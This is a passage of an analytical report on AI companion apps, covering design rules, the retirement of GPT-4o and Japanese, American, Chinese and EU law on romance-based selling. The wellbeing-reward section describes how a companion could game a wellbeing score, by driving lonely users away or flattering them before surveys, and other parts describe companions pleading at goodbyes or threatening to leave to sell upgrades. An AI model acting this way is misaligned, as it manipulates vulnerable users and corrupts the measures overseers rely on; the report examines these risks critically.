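| Pleas for care will hold attached users longer than new ones | Tamagotchi, *LovePlus* touch events and Okada's robots | Medium | People randomly assigned a month with a companion leave as quickly as people assigned a day |
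| Most single users who want a human partner will go on looking for one | Many married people also love characters, and dating simulations left little trace in fertility surveys | Medium | Two years later, most have stopped looking, while similar people without a companion have not |
| The same feature will affect attached users similarly in Japan and elsewhere | Players and fans became attached without believing that the character had a soul | Medium | In a trial across several countries, pleas or memory increase attachment only in Japan |
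| Private companions will isolate people more than characters they share with other fans | *LovePlus* players linked consoles, and Giard's players had to make friends | Low | People randomly assigned a private companion see their friends as often as people assigned a shared one |

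## Design rules that would protect lonely users

Several of these predicted effects depend on a company's design choices, such as whether a companion pleads with its user at the end of a conversation. A company could change these without taking a position on whether people should love characters. Design rules would have to cover general assistants as well as apps sold as companions. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members, found that relationships tended to begin by accident, while people were using a chatbot for something else.

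### Rewarding wellbeing instead of minutes

If training rewards a companion for minutes of use, the companion can learn to prolong goodbyes. A company could instead reward it for how its users are doing weeks later. The delay matters because, in De Freitas's week-long experiment, the relief users felt after a chat had mostly faded by the next day.

Training a companion this way reply by reply would be hard, because a lost job or a new friend affects someone's month far more than any one message does. But the company could randomly assign users to one of two versions and ask both groups the same questions a month later. If scores run from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference would require about 1,600 people per version, which a popular app could easily manage.

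A company that waited a month before judging a warm chatbot would be less likely to mistake its early appeal for lasting relief, which the British trial of warm and cold chatbots did not find. The company would still have to decide whether to remove a warm manner that contented users enjoy but that does nothing for the average person.

Training can also raise a wellbeing score without making anyone better off. Suppose 80 of an app's 100 users score 70 and the other 20, who are lonely, score 40, so the average is 64. If the companion becomes curt with the lonely users and they delete the app, the average rises to 70. The company can prevent this by including people who leave in the average, if they will still answer its questions.

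Other loopholes are harder to close. Just before the questionnaire arrives, a companion might tell users how much happier they seem. Or it might persuade a woman that friends are overrated, so that she feels less lonely because she wants less company, even though she sees nobody. Counting her meetings with friends would catch this, but a companion trained to increase that count could nag her into pointless meetings.

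It therefore seems safer to use wellbeing to check finished versions than to train on it directly, and to have someone outside the company ask the questions. Even then, a company that tests enough versions will eventually pick one that merely does well on the questionnaire.

### Goodbyes and messages

A rule on goodbyes has the strongest experimental support. When a user says she is leaving, the companion would reply once, without a question, a plea or a hint that it has more to say. In the farewell study, such additions kept people from leaving. Fear of losing customers is unlikely to make companies stop using such hints.

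Barring companions from objecting when users leave would take very little away from contented users, because anyone who wants to keep talking can type another message. The exception is a user who has created a possessive boyfriend character and wants him to object. An app could allow that as a setting and still provide a button that closes the chat with no reply.

The case for banning messages that the companion starts is less clear. Air Mail reports that Kondo's Miku sent him encouraging texts during the day, and he was very happy with her, so a ban would have taken away something he valued. A milder rule would let users choose the hours, stop the messages after two go unanswered, and forbid any that describe the companion as lonely. Nobody seems to have tested such limits separately. A company could do so by switching the messages off for a random half of its users for a month and asking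 whether they missed them.

### Sales and spending

Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, argues for a ban on undisclosed promotion inside affectionate conversations. He draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that each social setting has its own norms for how information should flow. A woman who tells her AI companion that she slept badly thinks she is confiding in it. If it recommends a mattress because the manufacturer paid, the company running it has used what she confided to sell her something. Figueroa accepts that a single pitch may do only trivial economic damage, but he worries more about the effect of millions of such conversations.

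Disclosure may not be enough, however, because a virtual boyfriend could tell a user that he is showing her an advertisement and add that it would mean a lot to him if she bought the product. A stricter rule would keep all selling on a separate page, in the company's own name, and stop the character from mentioning prices or upgrades. A contented user who likes buying gifts would need a few extra taps. The dark-pattern audit found apps that sell through the character, but it did not measure whether this makes people spend more.

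Spending caps would help users who overspend without any sales pitch. Figueroa cites a married man whose in-app purchases for a virtual girlfriend had reached $10,000 by the time his wife found out. A single cap for everyone would be too low for a well-paid engineer and too high for a student, so users could set their own when they sign up. Reductions would take effect at once and increases only after a week, to prevent users from raising the cap to spend more on a bad night.

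A spending cap works badly with random draws unless the maker also guarantees the prize, because a player may reach her limit without winning it. There is little direct evidence on caps for companions. In the *Mystic Messenger* survey, the biggest spenders loved their characters most, so a cap would mainly affect attached players, but the survey did not cover whether they regretted the spending. A spending cap also would not have limited Noguchi's ten hours a day.

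### Honesty about being an AI

A companion should tell the truth when somebody sincerely asks whether it is a person. This helps protect people from mistaking it for one, but it probably won't prevent attachment. Figueroa retells a story from the 1960s about ELIZA, an early chatbot that replied with simple open-ended questions. The secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, knew it was a program but still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. The teenagers who felt guilty about neglecting a chatbot also knew it was a program.

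It may be more useful to ban false statements about the companion's needs, such as a claim that it was lonely all day, because users are more likely to act on them. The British trial can't show how much such claims matter, because its warm chatbots also differed from the cold ones in other ways.

Frequent reminders would irritate people who already know they are talking to software. The forum that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied bans debate about whether AI is conscious, because its moderators think it distracts from what members came to discuss. A sensible rule would require companions to answer sincere questions truthfully and allow the fiction the rest of the time. Companies would sometimes misjudge which questions are sincere, and an unwanted true answer does less harm than a false one.

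### Encouraging human ties

A companion could also help its user spend time with other people, for instance by suggesting that she call a friend she has mentioned or by rehearsing a difficult conversation with her. There is some reason to encourage human contact, because some students became less lonely by texting a stranger and some teenagers used Character.AI less once they had friends. Neither finding shows that a chatbot's encouragement would lead to friendships, but a trial of the practice version would test that.

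Steering a fictosexual user towards dating would repeat the pressure that Matsuura's interviewees already get from relatives and colleagues. A designer can avoid much of this pressure by encouraging friendship rather than romance. In Orato's *Man enjoys years-long relationship with computer-generated hologram* (2024), Kondo says that he joined online communities of Miku fans and no longer felt alone. An app could similarly introduce willing users to each other, restoring some of the company that *LovePlus* players got from fellow fans.

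### How three services ended

None of these rules helps a user whose companion disappears. Gatebox gave owners of its limited-edition capsule about three and a half months' warning. SoraNews24 (2019) reported in December that the device would stop working at noon on 31 March 2020, and that owners could exchange it for a newer model for free until the end of May. According to Air Mail, the company was going to replace Miku with Azuma Hikari, so the exchange would have given Kondo a working capsule without the character he had married.

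Automaton quotes Kondo as saying that he held the wedding "because I thought I could be with her forever". He told Orato that he was lonely for a few days after the projection stopped, and wept while writing a farewell to Miku on his blog. He then decided that she had been in his mind all along. (Orato's article gives the wrong month for the wedding, so its details may not be reliable.) He now has a life-size doll of her at home, which no company can switch off.

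Sony's support for its robot dogs ended more slowly. Sony discontinued the AIBO in 2006 but kept a repair clinic open until March 2014, The Jakarta Post (2018) reports. By then it had run out of spare parts, according to *Japan's Robots*, an article on Nippon.com. Nobuyuki Norimatsu, a former Sony employee, founded A-Fun, a firm that took over the repairs using parts from dogs donated by other owners. Sony released a new aibo in January 2018 but did not resume repairs of the old ones.

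A-Fun had to take donated AIBOs apart for parts, so it asked the head priest of a temple in Chiba, near Tokyo, to hold a funeral for them first. National Geographic's *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs* reports that the temple held a service for 17 dogs in 2015 and had honoured about 800 in total by April 2018. Each dog wore a tag with its own name and its owner's. The donated dogs were useful to someone else, and their owners had a ritual to mark the end. This was possible because an AIBO runs without Sony's servers and a stranger with the right parts can repair it.

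### The loss of GPT-4o

Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI removed it on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, which probably upset users who thought of it as a partner. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying customers.

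Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, collected 150 posts from the first 48 hours and judged that 78% of those in Japanese expressed emotional attachment, compared with 38% of those in English. The sample is small and comes mostly from X, and the people who post about ChatGPT in the two languages may differ in other ways, so the gap is weak evidence that Japan is a special case. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found attachment in 27% of 1,482 posts. Some of the other users were angry about losing a carefully tuned work tool.

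OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The share must have been higher among paying customers if only they could choose it, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is still a great many people. Some of them began building their own versions before the deadline, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

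Wu used a language model to sort 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the relationship, and 31% mentioned its style and the quality of its replies. Among posts that made a demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% wanted access. About 12% asked for fair treatment during the change, such as reasonable notice or an adequate replacement. Under 4% asked for long-term preservation or a version they could run themselves, and 1% wanted compensation or similar redress.

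These figures describe committed protesters, who wrote about ten posts per account. Wu checked only the sorting of reasons, against one human reader on 200 posts. Demand for local versions may have been small because few people thought OpenAI would agree to one.

### Better ways to end a service

The simplest improvement is longer notice. Gatebox's customers had months, while ChatGPT's users had none the first time and 15 days the second. Naito recommends gradual rollouts and a short period when both the old and new models are available, so that people can try the replacement before they lose the original. This costs the company money and, if the old model is unsafe, exposes users to it for longer.

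Companion services could also let users export their memories. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examines about 800 Reddit posts on how relationships with AI companions end. Some people had moved a companion to another service by copying over its chat logs and a description of its personality. "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid," one wrote. Another felt unable to stop loading old conversations and letters into the software, despite knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again". An export preserves the conversations, but the next model may not talk in the same way, and how their companion talked was a large part of what #keep4o users wanted to keep.

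Only a final version that runs on the user's own machine would preserve that manner without depending on the company. Small companion apps could release one more easily than OpenAI, whose models are commercially valuable and may need more computing power than people have at home. Continued access for developers is a weaker substitute. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that GPT-4o remains available to programmers through its API, but Wu notes that four days after the retirement OpenAI withdrew the version that tracked ChatGPT, and that the newest fixed version dates from November 2024. Someone who connects to "GPT-4o" may therefore not get the character she remembers. A serious drawback of a local copy is that nobody can correct it if it turns out to encourage self-harm.

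A planned farewell would give the relationship an ending. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points out that relationships with AI have no natural endpoint, and offers the Tamagotchi as a model. Some of these virtual pets, if well cared for, grow up, find a mate and leave without dying. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no major companion platform that had designed an ending, so they sketched some. Their companion is a cloud, which suggests from the start that it won't last. It tells the user that what she practised will "leave with you, not with me", and the app lists what she has done, such as contacting a friend despite her anxiety.

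Nobody has tested these designs on people who are losing a companion. Poonsiriwong and colleagues base them partly on their finding that users who ended the relationship themselves found more closure. But people who choose to leave are probably readier to do so, which may explain the closure. The researchers also describe these users in a table as stuck in attempts to fix things, which contradicts their text. If choosing to leave does help, it is odd that one design has the companion propose the ending. A company could also misuse a farewell scene by selling a last chance to save the character, so the ban on sales pitches would have to apply especially there.

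### What companies had adopted by late 2026

OpenAI's documents show that it had adopted parts of several proposals. In the retirement notice, it promised to be clear about "what's changing and when". It had added settings for warmth and enthusiasm and was estimating users' ages in most markets to identify those under 18. It was also working on a version for adults based on the principle of "treating adults like adults". Wu cites an OpenAI statement that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. Reducing reliance is a different aim from prolonging use, though it doesn't necessarily improve wellbeing.

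The notice did not offer a farewell, an export of the character or a local version. It said that complaints about losing GPT-4o had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-4o, so anyone who had chosen it as a replacement had to start again.

Character.AI took the most drastic measure of any companion maker when it restricted open-ended chat for under-18s. Some users called the change "absolute hell", according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who support the ban but think the company should have prepared people for it. Flourish lets users say goodbye without trying to keep them in the chat, which shows that another of the proposals is practical, though the evidence is a test of the app and not a published commitment.

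### Protection and choice

OpenAI's attempts to protect people also show how protection can conflict with choice. In September 2025 its head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service might switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. A more careful model could help someone in danger, but a contented user would find her partner replaced by a stranger just when she had something important to say. About a fifth of the #keep4o posts that made demands objected to this kind of interference, and 13% objected to users being called addicted, deluded or similar slurs.

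There is a case for overriding such objections. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that people may fight the retirement of a model tuned to their emotions, which would make their attachment a safety problem in itself. Naito similarly argues that a company is less free to correct a model once many people love it. This is a good reason to fix problems early, but not to discount the protests, because people also object to losing things that are good for them.

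Rules on the seller's conduct avoid much of the conflict. Banning characters from pleading with users to stay or making sales pitches restricts the company but leaves users free to love whom they like. Kondo and a lonely student could use the same product under the same rules, and nobody would have to decide which of them was making a mistake. Steering users towards human partners, or switching models during a conversation, would require someone to make that judgement.

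Conduct rules don't fully remove the conflict. Some users want the jealous partner that a rule would forbid by default. A company has to give its companion some personality, and a warmth that suits one person may make another more dependent. If Turkle is right, even a polite and honest companion that never sells anything could make other people seem like hard work. Rules about selling wouldn't prevent that harm, which seems acceptable for adults while the evidence for the harm is so weak.

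Users can provide some of this protection themselves, as Noguchi did when she told Klaus not to indulge her. An app could let people set limits on hours or flattery when they are calm, then make them wait a day before loosening those limits. This respects their choice better than a limit set by the company, but it helps only those who see a need for limits. For everyone else the default settings matter most, and a company that profits from long sessions has little reason to choose cautious ones.

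## Laws against exploiting romantic feelings

A law can require companies to use cautious default settings even if doing so loses them money. Japan already restricts romance-based selling, the use of a customer's romantic feelings to make a sale. Its lawmakers had human sellers in mind, such as a man who courts women to sell them jewellery or a host who asks for champagne. California, New York and China have since adopted rules for AI companions, but these rules deal more with disclosure, suicide and children than with selling.

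### Cancelling a contract made for love

The Consumer Contract Act, in force since 2001, lets people cancel contracts a business obtained by certain unfair methods. According to the Consumer Affairs Agency's *Legal System Planning*, Japan revised the Act in 2018 in anticipation of a lower age of adulthood. Since 2022, people have been able to sign contracts on their own at 18 instead of 20. The revision added several protections for inexperienced buyers, including one against the abuse of romantic feelings.

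That protection is Article 4(3)(vi). In the government's English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Consumer Contract Act* (2000), a consumer can cancel if all of these conditions hold:

1. A business is soliciting the consumer to enter into a contract.
2. The consumer has little life experience.
3. The consumer has romantic or other fond feelings for the seller.
4. The seller knows that the consumer may wrongly believe the seller feels the same.
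5. The seller takes advantage of this and says the relationship will fail unless the consumer agrees to the contract.
6. The consumer feels overwhelmed and agrees as a result.

The consumer has one year to cancel, starting roughly when the pressure ends, and never more than five years from the date of the contract. Someone who didn't know at the time that she could cancel has to return only what she has actually gained. Few customers will sue over one necklace, but certified consumer groups can seek a court order to stop a business from using such methods on many people.

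The clause's conditions are narrow. If a man flatters a lonely customer for months and lets her work out for herself that a purchase would please him, she can't use the clause, because he has made no threat. The clause may also do little for a widow of 60, however lonely, if a court thinks she has plenty of life experience.

### How host clubs sold romance

An AFP report published by CTV News describes host-club customers who flirt with the male staff while buying champagne at inflated prices, sometimes spending tens of thousands of dollars in a night. The romance ranges from casual flirtation to sex after hours. John Reno, who owns a club in Tokyo's Kabukicho red-light district, said some hosts promise women a real relationship or marriage in return for their efforts. He called this "outright fraud" and denied that his staff do it.

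Many women could not pay their host-club bills at once. The government's outline of the 2025 reform, Japanese Law Translation's *Bill to Partially Amend the Act on Control and Improvement*, describes customers who ran up large debts. Hosts or managers then told them to earn the money through prostitution or in sex-related shops. Police say some hosts profited by introducing indebted customers to sex-trade brokers. Police received about 2,800 reports related to host clubs in 2024, up from 2,100 two years earlier. The reports include complaints about drinks that nobody had ordered, so the total doesn't show how often hosts used romance to sell.

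Arata Sakamoto, who runs a non-profit in Kabukicho, told AFP that businesswomen used to be the main customers, but young women with "no place to be" increasingly go to the clubs because they feel accepted there. Honda said something similar about anime. Unlike anime characters, however, the clubs can bill their customers for champagne after the visit.

The amended law, which took effect in June 2025, forbids clubs to lie about prices, serve things the customer did not order, or exploit romantic feelings to demand orders. These are compliance requirements, so a host who says "order this bottle or we're finished" may put his club's licence at risk. Criminal penalties apply to clubs that intimidate customers into ordering or paying, or that use threats or enticement to make them pay through sex work. The amendment also made losing a licence more serious by raising the maximum fine for a company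 that runs an unlicensed club from 2 million to 300 million yen.

Ran Sena, the owner of another club, called the law "too vague" and asked whether he must turn away a client who says she is about to fall in love with him. The outline doesn't suggest that he must, because the rule concerns what the club demands from her. It may be harder to judge a host who mentions that he is close to becoming the club's top seller and then says nothing more. Police have also told clubs to remove billboards that advertise a host's sales or rank. Customers had used these rankings as proof that their money was helping their oshi.

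### The 2012 action against complete gacha

In May 2012, the Consumer Affairs Agency acted against "complete gacha", a sales method that doesn't depend on romance. Phone games sold cards by random draw and gave a special prize to players who collected a full set. Completing a set of ten equally common cards takes about 29 draws on average, which costs about 8,800 yen at 300 yen a draw. The prize looks cheaper than it is because new cards come quickly at first. The last card alone takes ten draws on average, or 3,000 yen, because nine draws out of ten produce a card the player already has.

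The agency decided that this was "card matching", a type of prize offer that Japan already banned for ordinary goods. The large game companies dropped it within weeks, and the agency's revised guidelines took effect that July. Ordinary random draws, which can cost players even more, remained legal.

This rule depends only on how items are sold, unlike the romance rules. Suppose an app sold a virtual boyfriend's outfits by random draw and unlocked a wedding scene for anyone who owned them all. The app would probably break the rule even if its customers felt nothing for him, and the agency would not have to prove what anyone felt or knew.

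### An AI companion asks for an upgrade

Japanese courts do not appear to have applied either romance rule to an AI companion, so the following analysis uses an invented case and is not settled law. Aya is 20 and has paid 1,500 yen a month for a year to talk to Haru, a virtual boyfriend. Haru tells her they can't stay together unless she moves to the 6,000-yen plan. She panics and upgrades.

Some of the Consumer Contract Act's conditions are easy to meet. Aya is a consumer, the company is a business, and she agreed to new terms at a higher price. At 20, she can probably show that she has little life experience. Haru said plainly that the relationship would end, and she gave in at once. If she had thought about it for a week, the company could have argued that she was no longer overwhelmed.

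It is harder to say who solicited her. Aya loves Haru, but her contract is with the company, for which she feels nothing. The Act also covers third parties that a business commissions to sell for it, but software can't accept a commission. Emiko Maruyama, a law professor at Keio University, thinks consumer law can apply to an AI's sales pitch if the pitch counts as the company's own. That seems reasonable, since a company that profits from Haru's request can hardly blame someone else for it. For the Act to apply, a court would still have to treat Aya's love for Haru as love for the seller.

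The condition about mutual feelings doesn't cover users who know their companion has no feelings. If Aya believes that Haru loves her, a court could probably find that she is mistaken. But if she knows that he is a program without feelings, she has made no mistake for the company to exploit, even though she may be just as afraid of losing him. A notice saying "Haru has no feelings" could therefore help the company defend itself, so a rule requiring more honesty about companions might leave some attached users with less protection against romance-based selling.

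Aya would also have to prove that the company knew what she believed. Its employees may never have read her chats. Her messages are on its servers, and the software used them to write Haru's reply, but it is unclear whether a court would count that as knowledge. Knowledge would be easier to prove if a manager had told the developers to make characters threaten devoted users. It would be much harder to prove if training on sales alone had produced the line, although the threat would affect Aya in the same way.

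With slightly different wording, Haru could also fall outside the rule. He might say that an upgrade would mean a lot to him, or that he has a secret he can share only on the better plan. Neither is clearly a threat to end the relationship, and in the farewell experiment, hints like the one about a secret kept people longer than any other tactic. The company might instead send a notice that it deletes the memories of basic-plan companions after a year. That could frighten Aya as much as Haru's words did, but a court might see it as an ordinary statement of terms.

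The Act covers subscriptions only in part. Aya can challenge the upgrade because she agreed to something new. If Haru begs her not to cancel and she stays, she has made no new contract, so she has nothing to undo under the clause. The clause also doesn't cover a companion that keeps her talking until three in the morning on a flat fee. Another clause lets consumers cancel if a seller stops them from leaving the place where he is soliciting them, but it concerns leaving a physical place, not ending a chat.

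The Act might help in a different way if Haru asked for gifts such as bouquets. Consumers can cancel a purchase if the seller knew, when soliciting it, that the quantity greatly exceeded what is normal. The company's sales records would make its knowledge easier to prove, and Aya would not have to show that she was in love. But a court would have to decide what quantity of gifts for a virtual boyfriend is normal.

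The host-club rule fails at a much earlier step, because it applies to businesses that operate premises where they entertain customers with amusements, food or drink, and Haru is on a phone. If a bar displayed him on a screen and he told Aya to order champagne or lose him, the premises requirement would be met, and the dispute would probably be about whether an animated character can "entertain" a customer in the legal sense. As the government's outline words it, the romance rule for clubs doesn't require the customer to be inexperienced, so a lonely woman of 60 might have more protection in that bar than on her own phone.

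### The Consumer Commission's panel on AI

Japan's Consumer Commission set up an expert panel on AI and consumer problems in February 2026. The panel started from the Commission's survey of generative AI users from the same month. *10代中心 55％に利用者急増 内閣府消費者委員会生成AI調査* (2026) reports that 57% of users in the survey said AI had improved their lives and 1.5% said it had made them worse. About 60% worried about false information, and similar shares worried about privacy and about losing the ability to think and judge.

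These figures give only a rough picture of users as a whole, because the Commission surveyed 103 men and 103 women in each of seven age groups. People over 70 therefore counted as much as teenagers, although far fewer of them use AI. The 1.5% is also weak evidence that harm is rare. The panel noted that people often don't notice when something is affecting their decisions, so such problems seldom become known.

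At the panel's June meeting, Nomura, a researcher at Ryukoku University, defined dependence as a habit that once helped someone but now harms them and is hard to control (minutes in 消費者委員会, *人工知能（AI）技術の利用と消費者問題に関する専門調査会（第4回）議事録*, 2026). Long hours alone don't meet this definition, so Noguchi's ten hours a day with Klaus would count as dependence only if they damaged the rest of her life.

Nomura expects dependence on conversational AI to combine compulsive use with the kind of dependence people have on a partner. He said existing questionnaires mostly measure behaviour and miss the emotional side. Foreign questionnaires may also be poorly suited to Japan, because *amae*, the wish to be indulged by someone close, differs from what Americans mean by dependence. He was still developing a Japanese scale, so the panel could not say how many users were dependent.

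Sakashita, of the data-protection body JIPDEC, said he had learned from interviews with businesses that some looked for people who had just been through a breakup, using the videos they watched, their social media posts and their visits to advice sites. These businesses expected heartbroken people to judge less carefully, and steered them towards a purchase with a chatbot that never contradicted them. Sakashita's main example was diet products, and he mentioned livestream tips and romance-based selling as similar cases.

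This practice closely resembles an AI companion learning to keep users engaged when they are lonely at two in the morning, except that here people chose the targets. Sakashita had promised not to name the companies and said that not all businesses behave this way. His account is evidence that some companies target heartbroken people, but outsiders can't check it or say how common the practice is.

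The panel disagreed about where the law should intervene. Nomura relayed a view from a recent symposium that companies will not give up flattering chatbots, because flattery keeps customers. He suggested looking for the personality types most at risk. Otsuka, another member, replied that the law could place requirements on the companies instead. The chair, Kozuka, asked whether long use is a problem in itself or only becomes one when the company uses the relationship to sell something. Turkle disagrees over the same question with people who think the harm comes from how companies sell intimacy.

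Maruyama, the panel's deputy chair, focused her presentation of 20 August 2026 on digital vulnerability. Consumer law has usually treated vulnerability as a trait of certain people, such as the very young or the very old. Maruyama drew on research arguing that anyone can become vulnerable in the wrong circumstances, and that an online business can detect, exploit and create such moments. Someone who is normally well protected may become an easy target after a breakup, and giving her more information may not help.

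She found much the same gaps that appear in Aya's case. The romance clause and others like it assume a seller who meets the customer and acts "knowingly", so courts can't apply them flexibly to AI. An AI optimized for revenue may exploit a customer's weakness without anyone at the company intending it. The law also focuses on the moment a customer signs a contract and may miss problems that develop while the customer uses the service.

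Maruyama offered several changes for discussion. The Consumer Contract Act could apply whenever an AI's conduct fits a clause, without proof of what the company knew. Companies could have a duty to take some care of users during a long relationship with an AI. Buyers could be allowed to reconsider a purchase that an AI led them to, which would be new because Japan's cooling-off right does not cover online sales. The first change would help Aya most, since she could then rely on what Haru said. If she knew he was a program, though, it would help her only if lawmakers also changed the condition about mutual feelings.

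Maruyama thinks the state can easily justify stopping an AI from exploiting someone's weakness, but would find it harder to justify requiring companies to prevent dependence in general. Such a duty could be paternalistic, and the state would have to explain why it doesn't regulate other kinds of dependence. This seems right, and Kondo and other contented users would probably agree.

A separate group at the Consumer Affairs Agency is reviewing the Consumer Contract Act. One of its proposals would let people end a contract if they had trouble judging it properly and the consequences were serious. Aya would not have to prove love or inexperience, but an extra 4,500 yen a month might not count as a serious consequence. These were all proposals in 2026, and the AI panel does not seem to have published a final report by early December.

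### Disclosure and crisis rules in the United States

The most common rule for AI companions requires them to disclose that they are not human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires this notice if a reasonable person might otherwise think they were talking to a human. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires it at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026).

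Most people with virtual partners don't need such notices. The Congressional Research Service notes that users may stop noticing repeated labels, and cites research suggesting that constant warnings could harm the mental health of vulnerable people. A woman who turns to her companion after a funeral, for example, may not benefit from being told every three hours that it isn't a person.

California and New York also require companion services to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. This rule protects adults as well as children, and it is probably the most useful of these duties for a lonely adult in danger. It does not help someone whose loneliness never becomes a crisis, such as a man who has talked only to his companion for a year and feels calm about it.

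### Rules for minors

Most newer American rules concern children. SB 243 requires services to take steps to keep sexually explicit material from users they know to be minors, and to remind those users every three hours to take a break. On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, also called Adam's Law. Companies must now either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The wider package that the governor signed also limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

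SB 1119 could affect adults indirectly. A company that doesn't want to check ages would have to treat adults as children, which might give them some protection from manipulative companions but might also end romances they enjoy. Companies with many paying adults will probably prefer to check ages, in which case the law will change little for lonely adults except that they will have to prove their age.

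Asking users for their age is a poor check. Researchers at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, tested three apps for BEUC, the European consumer organisation. When they gave an age below the limit, Character.AI and Snapchat's chatbot refused to register them. Both then accepted the same email address with an older age, though on Character.AI the researchers first had to complete an extra step or clear their browser data. Replika kept the address blocked, but a teenager could presumably use another one.

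Congress has considered several bills on chatbots, most of them about minors. The Congressional Research Service counted more than ten states with chatbot laws by August 2026, and many of those laws take effect in 2027. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer regulator, has asked seven companies how they assess and limit the effects of companion chatbots on minors.

### Rules on manipulation and dependence

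An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have required companies to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, a method that resembles gacha. Legislators removed that rule before they passed the bill. Under the final law, a companion may have to disclose that it is an AI and refer a suicidal user for help, but the law does not stop it from asking an adult to keep chatting.

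China went further on 10 April 2026, when its internet regulator and four other departments issued rules for AI services that imitate human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). The rules took effect on 15 July. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the risks that prompted the rules. A December 2025 draft directly addressed prolonged goodbyes by telling companies not to obstruct users who wanted to leave. It also told them not to make dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal.

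The Chinese rules also require companies to act before anyone complains. Providers must assess a service's safety and report to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* explains that the rules limit how models behave and make providers liable for violations. Stricter rules for minors cover content that could encourage unsafe behaviour or provoke extreme emotions, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026).

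These duties fit lonely adults better than the American ones, because they address a companion's conduct before a crisis occurs. But besides protecting users, they are also meant to serve national security and the public interest, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Reports on intimate services could give the state considerable influence over what people's companions may say. In early December 2026, the rules were less than five months old, too new for anyone to know whether they reduce dependence.

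The European Union has the broadest ban on manipulation, but it may miss many lonely people. Article 5 of its AI Act forbids AI systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. BEUC's report points out that the European Commission's guidelines leave out loneliness and grief. Bereavement alone therefore doesn't entitle a recently widowed woman to protection under this part of the Act.

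Another part of Article 5 bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies to everybody, but only if the techniques cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Psychological harm can qualify, and a company can break the rule even if its developers didn't mean to manipulate anyone. But it would be hard to call another 90 seconds of chat significant harm, though such small delays may add up over a year. BEUC argues in its report that the design of AI companions breaks this ban, which is hard to reconcile with its complaint that the law is too unclear and the threshold too high.

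Europe's older law on unfair commercial practices might suit Aya's case better than Japan's romance clause. It forbids misleading or aggressive practices that distort a consumer's decision to buy, and Aya would not have to show that she thought Haru loved her. The usual test is how an average, reasonably informed consumer would react. If a practice targets an identifiable group that is vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, the test is how an average member of that group would react. It is unclear whether lonely people count as such a group. BEUC also says in its report that the law doesn't cover design practices that manipulate people without an obvious false claim, and wants a planned Digital Fairness Act to ban addictive features.

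### Who enforces the rules for adults

A law may cover lonely adults but leave them to enforce it themselves. The table compares what the main laws offer an adult and who can enforce them.

| Law | Protection for a lonely adult | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's Consumer Contract Act | Can cancel after a romantic threat, if inexperienced and mistaken about the seller's feelings | The consumer cancels; certified groups can seek court orders |
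| Japan's amusement-business law | None for app users; covers clubs with premises | Action against the club's licence; criminal penalties for intimidation |
| California's SB 243 | Notice of AI where users might be misled; crisis referral | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York's companion law | Repeated notice of AI; crisis referral | The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
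| China's 2026 measures | Limits on companions' behaviour; safety assessments | Internet regulators |
| EU AI Act | Notice of AI; ban on manipulation that causes significant harm | Public authorities; fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned manipulation |

Regulators can probably handle this problem better than lawsuits can. Someone who loves her companion may not want to sue its maker, especially if the company could respond by closing her account. Many people would also be embarrassed to read their chats aloud in court. A regulator can act without a user's complaint, as the Japanese agency did over complete gacha, and can order a change for every user.

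In May 2025, Italy's privacy authority fined Luka, the maker of the AI companion Replika, 5 million euros for breaking data-protection law. The authority found that Luka lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data and had an inadequate privacy policy and weak age checks. The fine did not concern emotional manipulation, but companions need personal data to remember their users, so privacy law gives regulators some power over them until clearer rules exist.

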